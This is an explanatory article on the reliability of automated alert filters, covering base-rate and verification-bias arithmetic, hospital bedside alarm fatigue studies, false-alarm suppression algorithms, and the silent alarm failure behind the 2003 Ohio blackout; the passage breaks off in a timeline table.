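# Reliability of automated alert filtering, and when human review can be reduced

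## What an alert filter does and why its misses are hard to see

Automated alert filtering uses a rule or a statistical model to decide which of a monitoring system's alerts a person will look at. A monitor is any system that watches a stream of events, such as heart rhythms on a ward, card payments or traffic on a company's network, and raises an alert when something looks abnormal. Monitors often raise more alerts than the staff can examine, so a filter closes some, delays others and passes the rest on. The discard pile consists of the events the monitor did not flag and the alerts the filter closed. An organisation that wants to put fewer people on review needs to know how many real anomalies are in that pile, but they are hard to count because nobody examines it.

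### The alert chain

A detector checks each event and either raises an alert or does nothing. The filter then passes the alert to a human reviewer or closes it. The reviewer investigates each alert that passes and labels it as real or not. A response follows, such as a nurse going to the bedside or a bank blocking the card.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the filter used by teams that monitor an organisation's computer networks. The filter is a function that takes an alert's features and returns "pass" or "suppress". Its designers try to minimise the false negative rate, the share of malicious alerts it suppresses, while still suppressing a target share of all alerts. A suppressed attack can do unlimited damage, while a harmless alert that gets through only takes up some of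 an analyst's time, so the sensible threshold is conservative. The survey gives a false negative rate below 2% as the typical limit in production. The filter works only on existing alerts, so it cannot recover events for which the detector raised no alert, and its own misses add to the detector's.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners, followed by a qualitative study with 21. The practitioners complained of high false-positive rates, but most of the alerts they meant were true alarms with a legitimate explanation, which analysts may choose to ignore. These are better described as nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but call for no action. The difference matters because a filter that learns to close nuisance alerts is learning which unusual behaviour is normally innocent, and an intruder with a stolen password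 may behave in much the same way.

An organisation can reduce human review in several ways. It can assign fewer reviewers to each item, as when one radiologist reads a scan that two used to read. It can have people review only a sample. Or it can drop human review for some classes of alert and let the filter close them.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 events in a day and 100 of them are real anomalies. The base rate, the share of all events that are real anomalies, is then 1 in 10,000. The detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies. Its specificity, the share of harmless events that don't trigger an alert, is also 99%, so its false-alarm rate is 1%. With 999,900 harmless events, that rate produces 9,999 false alerts.

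A filter then closes 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones.

| | Real | Not real | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Alerts from the detector | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 | 0.98% |
| Alerts the filter closes | about 5 | about 9,499 | about 9,504 | 0.05% |
| Alerts a person sees | about 94 | about 500 | about 594 | 15.8% |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real. For the detector alone it is 99 divided by 10,098, or about 1%, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of harmful events and 99% of harmless ones. The negative predictive value is the share of events without alerts that were harmless. The detector raised no alert for 989,902 events and was wrong about one of them, so this value is 99.9999%.

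The filter has wrongly closed 5 of the 99 real alerts, but it does very well by the measures a manager is likely to see. It cuts the queue by 94%, and an alert that reaches a reviewer is sixteen times as likely to be real as one in the unfiltered queue. About 99.95% of its closures are correct.

A filter that closed every alert without examining any would be correct 99.02% of the time, compared with 99.95% for this one, because 99.02% of the alerts were false. It would also miss all 99 real ones. A good filter and a useless one therefore differ by less than one percentage point on this measure. If the filter's miss rate rose fourfold, so that it closed 20 real alerts a day, the share of correct closures would fall only to 99.79%.

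Real alert streams can be more lopsided than this. Ndichu and colleagues cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues found that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large security operations centre were linked to a true attack. At that ratio, closing every alert would be correct about 99.99% of the time.

A high negative predictive value can also accompany a low catch rate in medicine, where the condition is far more common. *Negative predictive value of fecal immunochemical testing in significant bowel disease screening* pooled studies of a stool test and found a negative predictive value of up to 0.90. The pooled sensitivity was 0.65, so the test missed about a third of the patients with disease.

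### Axelsson's argument

The classic statement of the problem comes from computer security. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. The probability that a given record belongs to an intrusion is then 2 in 100,000. He put this into Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that an alarm is genuine as

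P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)],

where P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) the false-alarm rate. Because P(not I) is 0.99998, the false-alarm term swamps everything else in the denominator. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% changes the answer surprisingly little, from 66% to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 brings it down to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, and he expected the position to worsen, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

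He had to guess how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he borrowed from studies of plant control, which suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Clinicians call a similar decline in response alarm fatigue. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later experiment, run by Dutt and colleagues in 2012, in which people judged simulated alarms, 32% of them real. Participants who had trained on a stream with 52% real alarms caught more of the threats and raised fewer false alarms than those who had trained on 12%. This is a fair argument for filtering, since reviewers may judge alerts better when more of those they see are real. The experiment did not test rates close to the 1% in the worked example.

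Axelsson's paper also calculates the probability that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm. He remarked that the result "raises no cause for concern", because intrusions are so rare that the value stays near 1 whatever the detection rate. The arithmetic is right, but a figure that barely depends on the detection rate is worthless as a check on the detector. An unplugged detector would catch nothing, yet its silence would still be correct for 99.998% of records.

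Treating a lack of alerts as evidence of safety is false reassurance if the monitor could not have raised one. Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that it is more likely when all is well than when something is wrong. The unplugged detector is equally likely to be silent in either case, so its silence carries no information. With the detector in the worked example, silence is 99 times as likely after a harmless event as after a real anomaly. Adding the filter reduces that ratio to about 17, because roughly 6 of every 100 real anomalies now never reach a person. The filter also lowers the negative predictive value from 99.9999% to 99.9994%, a change nobody would notice.

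*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes staff at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, who checked health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. On a day with few alerts, the staff could not tell whether public health was calm or someone had set the thresholds wrongly. The group eventually replaced the thresholds with a ranking of the day's most unusual data points, so the staff always had something at the top of the list to judge by.

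A milder case is *The War Against Spam* (2007), Google's account of its email filtering, which treats how rarely users check their spam folders as evidence that the filter is precise. This reasoning has some support, because people who are waiting for a message will look for it. But the measure leaves out lost messages that users did not know were coming, since they had no reason to look for them.

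### Verification bias

The example so far assumes that somebody knows there were 100 real anomalies. In practice, an organisation learns whether an event was a real anomaly by checking it, and it mostly checks the events the monitor flagged. An anomaly that the monitor misses and nobody checks is left out of the calculation, so measured sensitivity is too high. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

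Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, use a hypothetical screening programme to show the size of the effect. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. If disease is as common in the unbiopsied patients as in biopsied patients with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease. The scan then detected only 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%.

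Differences of about this size occur in real studies. The reference site Catalog of Bias, in its entry *Verification bias*, cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer. Researchers confirm the test's results by colonoscopy, but often only for people who test positive. The test's average sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with this bias and 0.36 in studies without it.

The error also occurs in newer work. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a September 2026 review of tests for thyroid nodules, lists verification bias as the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covers. Laboratory confirmation generally existed only for nodules that surgeons had removed, and the review describes the reported performance of AI models trained and tested on those patients as "likely optimistic".

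*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot et al., 2011) explains that predictive values remain unbiased when the decision to check depends only on the test result. A team that investigates every alert its filter passes can therefore accurately measure how many of them are real, but not how many real alerts the filter closed. A dashboard built from reviewed alerts can be accurate and still omit the number needed to judge whether the filter is safe.

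The biopsy example shows that statistical correction is possible in principle, but the result depends heavily on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if doctors had found 2 diseased patients among the 40 with normal scans, 87% if they had found 1, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the confirming test. They measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and set the true value at 0.750. Most of the corrected estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860, which is about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the confirming test.

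The operator of an alert filter is in the same position, because a good filter leaves few misses to find. In the worked example, about 1 closed alert in 1,900 is real, so a reviewer who reopened 500 closures at random would have about a three in four chance of finding no misses.

### Losing the labels along with the reviewers

Reviewers catch anomalies, and their verdicts also provide the labels needed to judge the filter. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day, where each alert triggers an investigation that supplies the label. A case that raises no alert is not investigated and gets no prompt label.

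A filter is easy to test while people still review every alert. The operator can run it in shadow, recording which alerts it would have closed without closing them, and compare that record with what the reviewers found. In the worked example, this would reveal the 5 lost alerts on the first day. Once the filter starts closing alerts, reviewers no longer see the ones it closes, so the operator can't make this comparison. Reviewers then confirm 94 real anomalies a day instead of 99. If anomalies arrive independently of one another, the daily count already varies by about 10 either way, so the drop looks like normal variation.

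D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses the general form of this difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. In his example, a lender's loan officers approve some applications and refuse others. The lender can check a model's judgement on the approved loans, because those borrowers either repaid or defaulted. It cannot check applications that the officers refused and the model would have approved, because there was no loan and so no outcome. The lender can only bound the results for these cases, by assuming first that all of them would have repaid and then that all would have defaulted.

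In the worked example, there are 94 confirmed anomalies and 9,504 closures that nobody examined, so the same calculation puts the filter's sensitivity anywhere between 1% and 100%. The lower end is implausible given what else the operator knows, especially the 5% miss rate from the shadow period. It is reasonable to keep using that rate as long as anomalies still look as they did then, but the operator cannot tell from records made after the switch whether they do.

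Retraining can make a filter less reliable. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, warns that users never see the items a filter blocks, so a model trained on user reports learns from a biased sample. The guide recommends letting a small random share of traffic through unfiltered, which amounts to sampling the discarded alerts. If an operator instead logs every closed alert as harmless, the missed anomalies enter the training data as examples of what to close.

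Ways of reducing review differ in the evidence they preserve. If one reader replaces two, every item still gets a label, but no second reader can disagree with it. Reviewing a random sample still gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate, but with a wide margin of error. Ending review for a whole class of alert leaves that class without labels unless they come from another source.

Some misses come to light later. In card fraud, the customer may notice a payment that the filter missed, but this takes longer. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that the true status of an unalerted payment becomes known only after the cardholder has had a chance to report it, perhaps several days later, and that some customers rarely read their statements. Symptoms may likewise reveal a missed cancer. But an intruder who copies files and leaves may never give anyone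 a reason to reopen the alert.

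## Hospital bedside monitors: what too many alarms do to staff

Hospital bedside monitors usually send their alarms straight to staff. A monitor sounds when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and nurses do the filtering by deciding which alarms to answer. The monitors also record the signals behind each alarm, so an expert can check later whether it was right. This lets researchers measure how many alarms are false and test the common claim that false alarms make people slower to respond to real ones.

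### How many alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) examined every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors of all 461 patients treated that month produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

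Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms, of six types that the hospital had set to sound. They examined all seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, along with blood pressure and oxygen signals where these existed. When two of them independently judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Number | True | Share false |
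|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 260 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 107 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 502 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 224 | 94.8% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 272 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 40 | 96.7% |

Accuracy varied widely by type of alarm. About two in three alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were correct, compared with about one in thirty for ventricular bradycardia. One patient also had a large effect on the average, accounting for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

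These figures cover only the alarms that sounded. The annotators did not search the recordings for arrhythmias that the monitors missed, so the study measures positive predictive value but not sensitivity.

Other studies count alarms that called for no action, whether or not they were technically correct. *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit* (van de Ruit, 2025) cites a range of 87% to 97% for the share of such alarms in children's intensive care. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a week-long count by Lawless, published in 1994, in which only 119 of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit led to a change in treatment.

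### Why monitors raise so many

Many of the San Francisco alarms were for conditions that doctors do not treat. Premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, set off 854,901 alarms, a third of the total. When hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms in the late 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to lethal arrhythmias and gave drugs to suppress the beats. A trial published in 1989 linked the drugs to more deaths than placebo, and doctors stopped treating the beats. Monitors were still raising these alarms 25 years later, although this hospital had set them to be silent.

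Treatment guidelines also advise against treating accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of six or more beats from the heart's lower chambers at 50 to 100 a minute. The manufacturer had set this alarm to a silent message by default, but the hospital had raised it to an audible warning. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and none was associated with a cardiac arrest.

Default limits cause further alarms when they do not suit the patient. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the default upper limit was 130. The nurse did not change the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Failing to adjust limits seems to be common. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, the limit differed from the preset value in only 1.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition.

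The monitor's software was also at fault. The patient with 5,725 alarms had heartbeats that looked small in most leads, so the monitor failed to count them and raised alarms for slow rhythms and pauses, even though one chest lead showed the beats clearly. Across the study, the annotators could see heartbeats in at least one lead in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use every lead and count smaller waves as heartbeats if they match the patient's pulse. The pulse check is needed because the upper chambers can go on producing small electrical waves after the lower chambers stop, and a monitor that counted those waves as heartbeats would stay silent during a cardiac arrest.

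Poor electrodes mattered less than the researchers had expected. Only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal. Many occurred when a patient moved briefly during an otherwise good recording, for instance while brushing their teeth, and a fresh electrode would not prevent these alarms.

Some technical alarms about the signal warn of a serious problem. If interference lasts long enough, the San Francisco monitors suspend all arrhythmia detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, and sound a technical alarm. A nurse who has stopped paying attention to technical alarms might ignore this one, and the monitor would then raise no further alarms for arrhythmias, even lethal ones.

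### Whether false alarms slow nurses down

In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert on alarm safety in 2013. Van de Ruit cites a 2013 report of 80 alarm-related deaths between 2009 and 2012. The Commission's National Patient Safety Goal for 2014, NPSG.06.01.01, required hospitals to make their alarm systems safer, as *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* recounts.

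Such deaths show that staff sometimes miss important alarms. They are weaker evidence that too many alarms are the reason, because a nurse can also miss an alarm while busy with another patient or after somebody has turned the volume down.

Laboratory experiments can test for cause because the experimenter controls how many alarms are real. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) cites two such experiments from 1995, one by Getty and colleagues and one by Bliss and colleagues. Participants quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to respond more slowly, when many were false. Bliss and colleagues called this behaviour probability matching. A person who matches answers alarms about as often as the alarms are real, for example about one in ten if one in ten is real.

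If nurses answered only one alarm in ten and chose which ones at random, they would answer only one real emergency in ten, which would be disastrous on a ward. Answering so few would do much less harm if nurses could tell which alarms were likely to matter. So the hospital studies need to show which alarms nurses answer late, as well as the average response time.

Bonafide and colleagues used up to six cameras per room to film 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a children's hospital, half of them in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to an intervention or a consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

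The researchers then measured how long nurses took to come in, or look through a window or door, after alarms that could have signalled a life-threatening condition and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared this response time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the minutes until nurses had responded to half of these alarms, and to 90% of them.

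| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after the heaviest exposure as after the lightest. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The heaviest-exposure category included only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

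This is an association, and alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. The study also counted earlier alarms from the same child, so a nurse who had already gone to that bed several times for nothing had some reason to expect another false alarm. Responding slowly because of that expectation is different from becoming numb to alarms in general, but the two would look the same on film.

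The group's second study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017, was larger and could examine several factors together. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the main results. The researchers filmed the care of 100 children on a medical unit, where the monitors raised 11,745 alarms. Only 50 were actionable, or about 1 in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

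Response times did vary with other factors. Nurses reached lethal-arrhythmia alarms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm had needed intervention and 10.7 if none had. They were also slower when the child's family was in the room. Workload, which the first study could not adjust for, made a large difference. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6.

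Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. This suggests they were sorting alarms by likely importance fairly well. But 50 alarms is a small sample, and an average can hide a few slow responses. The definition of "actionable" may also make the average look better than it should. A nurse who arrives quickly while a child's oxygen is low may step in, and the alarm then counts as actionable. If the nurse arrives ten minutes later, the child may have recovered, and the same alarm may count as a nuisance. Reviewers could correct for this by marking alarms that should have led to action, but that is hard to judge from a recording.

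Sorting by experience also has a weakness. A nurse might reasonably respond later to a child who has a history of false alarms and family at the bedside, but that child would be in the most danger if an alarm were real.

The second study does not rule out alarm fatigue that builds up over years. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become desensitised, or they may have been better at knowing which alarms could wait, and response times alone cannot show which.

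More recent evidence also suggests that staff keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider urgent, even when alarms are more frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. The time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 for low-severity ones. The busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling the load would add roughly one second for high-severity alarms and 25 seconds for low-severity ones. These are again associations, and confirming an alarm does not necessarily mean going to the patient.

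Air traffic control provides a counterexample from outside medicine. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied how controllers respond to warnings that two aircraft may come too close. They found many nuisance alerts but not the loss of response they had expected, possibly because controllers follow the aircraft on a screen and can judge a warning against what they already know. A nurse in another room may have little information besides the sound of the alarm.

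The laboratory work therefore supports a causal effect of false alarms, at least when people have few other clues, but the hospital studies have not established one. The larger of the two filmed studies did not find the short-term effect that the smaller one had suggested. If nurses already reach most actionable alarms within a minute, filtering out false alarms would save them time and spare patients the noise, but it might do little to speed up responses to actionable alarms.

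### Changing limits, delays and electrodes

An alarm delay is a simple filter that keeps the monitor silent unless a reading stays abnormal for a set time. Delays remove many alarms because most abnormal readings are brief. A 2026 study from a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70%. However, Welch used stored data and had no information on how the longer delay would have affected patients.

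Stored data can also mislead about which alarms were harmless. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in one unit ended without anyone silencing them. The log could not show whether the babies had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. In the second case the alarm had been useful, and delaying it might have left the baby short of oxygen for longer.

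Delaying alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, can improve positive predictive value and still be unsafe. The San Francisco study found 168 true alarms for this rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 25 of these episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second rule would have removed 85% of the alarms. A 30-second rule would have left 12, all for life-threatening events, in six patients, five of whom died. The 30-second rule looks excellent by positive predictive value, but each of those 12 alarms would have sounded half a minute into a cardiac arrest, and Drew and colleagues called the rule too extreme.

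The trial in *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) compared two neuroscience intensive care units at the same hospital over two 31-day periods. Both units followed their usual practice in the first period. In the second, the experimental unit used a lower oxygen saturation limit (88%) and a 15-second delay. Its nurses also rubbed patients' skin with fine abrasive paper and put on new, higher-quality electrodes every day.

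The rate of low-oxygen alarms fell in the experimental unit and rose in the other. The electrode care made no significant difference to technical alarms, critical arrhythmia alarms, or the share of arrhythmia alarms that were false. This fits the earlier finding that few false alarms came with a poor signal. The trial was randomised but had only one unit in each group, so any other change in one unit between the two periods could have affected the result.

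Wider changes to the settings do not guarantee an improvement either. The pilot project *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* trained staff in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit and changed the default settings, including turning off alarms for atrial fibrillation, pauses and several patterns of extra beats. According to its full title, these measures were "insufficient to improve alarm fatigue".

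Some of those alarms can be useful. Drew's group would silence repeated alarms for atrial fibrillation that staff already know about. It would keep an alarm for when the fibrillation starts, because the patient may need prompt treatment, and another for when it ends, because staff should then check for a stroke. The group also points out that extra beats, normally harmless, can precede a lethal arrhythmia in patients who take certain drugs, so an alarm that is a nuisance for most patients may give early warning for a few.

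Training has improved nurses' responses to alarms in at least one place. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared responses before and after nurses received written guidance. The share of alarms that nurses checked, interpreted and acted on rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half of the alarms still received a response that the study classed as ineffective, such as silencing the alarm without investigating it.

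### Algorithms that suppress false alarms

A more ambitious approach is to have software examine the signals behind each alarm and suppress alarms that look false. The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge of 2015 was a public competition to build such software. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* describes the competition's data, which consisted of 1,250 recordings from four hospitals in the United States and Europe and monitors by three manufacturers. Each recording had two ECG leads, at least one signal of the patient's pulse, and one alarm that experts had labelled true or false.

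The alarms covered five conditions: asystole, extremely slow heart rate, extremely fast heart rate, ventricular tachycardia, and ventricular fibrillation or flutter. Entrants received 750 recordings to develop their methods, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for testing. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* notes that the test recordings came from different patients. An algorithm therefore could not score well simply by learning the peculiarities of the training patients.

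The task had two versions. In the real-time version, the algorithm had only the five minutes of signal before the alarm. In the retrospective version, it also had the 30 seconds after it. The scoring penalised suppressing a true alarm more heavily than letting a false one through, because missing a true alarm does more harm. This also discouraged the simple strategy of suppressing every alarm.

According to the review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, the winning real-time methods suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With the additional 30 seconds, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones.

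In one month, the five San Francisco units had 869 true alarms and 3,934 false ones for asystole, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia combined. These counts can be used to estimate what the competition's rates would mean in practice, but only roughly, because the competition defined some of these conditions slightly differently and its rates also cover other types of alarm.

| | No filter | Real-time filter | Filter with 30 more seconds |
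|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that sound | 3,934 | 472 | 787 |
| True alarms that sound | 869 | 799 | 860 |
| True alarms suppressed | 0 | 70 | 9 |
| Share of sounding alarms that are true | 18% | 63% | 52% |

About 98% of the alarms that the real-time filter would have suppressed were false, but it would also have silenced 70 true alarms in the month, more than two a day. The longer wait would have let 61 of those through, along with 315 more false alarms, or about five false alarms for each true one.

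The harm depends on which true alarms the filter suppresses. Most true episodes of ventricular tachycardia in San Francisco were too short to need treatment, and 334 of the 869 true alarms came from the patient whose implanted device ended each episode. But 12 were for sustained, life-threatening episodes. If the real-time filter suppressed true alarms at random, at its overall rate of 8%, there would be a 63% chance that it silenced at least one of those 12. The chance may be much lower if sustained arrhythmias are easier to recognise, but a hospital would need the loss rate for the dangerous episodes specifically to know.

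The 1% loss rate is encouraging but imprecise, because the hidden test set had only 500 alarms and 1% of the true ones is at most five. In live use, the filter would also have to delay each alarm by 30 seconds to get the additional signal, which is a long delay when a patient's heart has stopped.

Most of this research focuses on whether an alarm is technically correct. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein et al., 2022) reviewed 69 publications and found that most of those aiming to reduce the number of alarms did not consider whether a correct alarm mattered clinically. A filter that removed every false alarm would still let through every true alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, although none of them needs treatment.

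Predicting which alarms need action appears to be harder. Van de Ruit built a model for this in a Dutch children's intensive care unit, using data from 26 patients. The best version caught between 36% and 49% of the actionable alarms and correctly dismissed between 51% and 70% of the others, which is about as good as chance. Van de Ruit attributes the failure to the small dataset, labels assigned after the event, and missing information about the patients' care. Nurses interviewed for the project also said that nonactionable alarms can serve as early warnings. For example, brief dips in oxygen may not need a response individually, but a run of them can be a sign that a child is getting worse.

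### Fewer alarms and patient outcomes

In their review, Chromik and colleagues conclude that there is strong evidence computer systems can relieve alarm fatigue. But they found no standard way to measure alarm fatigue, and they warn that researchers are less likely to publish methods that failed. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that software can reduce the number of alarms.

Having fewer alarms is a benefit in itself, because noise disturbs patients' sleep and interrupts staff. But the count would also fall if a filter suppressed the wrong alarms, so a lower count does not show that patients are as safe as before. The recent studies do not settle this question. Johansson and colleagues measured how often alarms sounded and how fast staff confirmed them, and the Kenyan study's main finding is about the number and duration of alarms.

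Mammone planned to compare deaths in hospital and emergency resuscitation calls in the six months before and after the change, and concluded that the new oxygen settings reduced alarms safely. But such events are rare. In the San Francisco study, 17 of 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in a month. At that rate, a unit with a dozen patients would see about 19 arrests in six months, and that number would commonly vary by about four either way by chance. If a new setting caused three more arrests in six months, a comparison of this size would probably not detect the increase.

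## The 2003 blackout and the 1997 Guam crash: warnings that did not sound

When interference stops the San Francisco bedside monitors from detecting arrhythmias, they sound a technical alarm, so a nurse may find out. On 14 August 2003, the alarm program in an Ohio power company's control room had a silent failure, a fault that stops a monitor from working without giving any sign. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in good order, and three major power lines failed before they learned otherwise.

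Six years earlier, a Boeing 747 had flown into a hill on Guam. A ground-based system should have warned air traffic controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the aviation authority had restricted the system to cut nuisance alerts. Staff saw no alerts in either case, but a heartbeat signal or a spare computer, which can guard against a failed monitor, would not have helped on Guam because nothing in the system had broken.

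### How FirstEnergy's alarms stopped

The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The blackout spread from there across parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

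Grid operators cannot watch every switch and voltage reading at once, so their control system raises an alarm when a switch changes position or a reading crosses a limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The company's later analysis suggested that the alarm program never finished processing one alarm, and that new data piled up behind it until its memory buffers overflowed.

The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data and sending them to neighbouring organisations. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly. An alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's could not do this.

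At 14:41 the FirstEnergy server that ran the alarm program failed, and the system automatically moved its programs to a standby server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last value received. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported this, although a recorded call at 15:01 mentions "flatlining".

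Each server failure sent an automatic page to the company's computer support staff, who finished restarting the main server at 15:08. The alarm program was still frozen, but the diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the staff believed the repair had worked. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and there is no indication that they had told the operators about the server failures.

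The support staff did not know the alarms had failed until an operator told them at 15:42. Only a restart of the whole system could have fixed the problem. The staff discussed this with the operators, who thought the grid was too precarious to lose the system's remaining functions during a restart. FirstEnergy restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

### Calls that contradicted the screen

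The control room went 88 minutes without alarms, from the last valid alarm to the operator's report at 15:42. The table lists the failures alongside the information that reached the operators. A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it. The lines named here all ran at 345,000 volts and carried power towards Cleveland and Akron.

| Time | Grid and computers | What reached the control room |
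|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm; the program stalls soon after | No notice of the fault |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility calls about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | Main server fails | No notice; support staff receive a page |
| 14:54 | Standby server fails | Slow screens and flat charts |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | No alarm |
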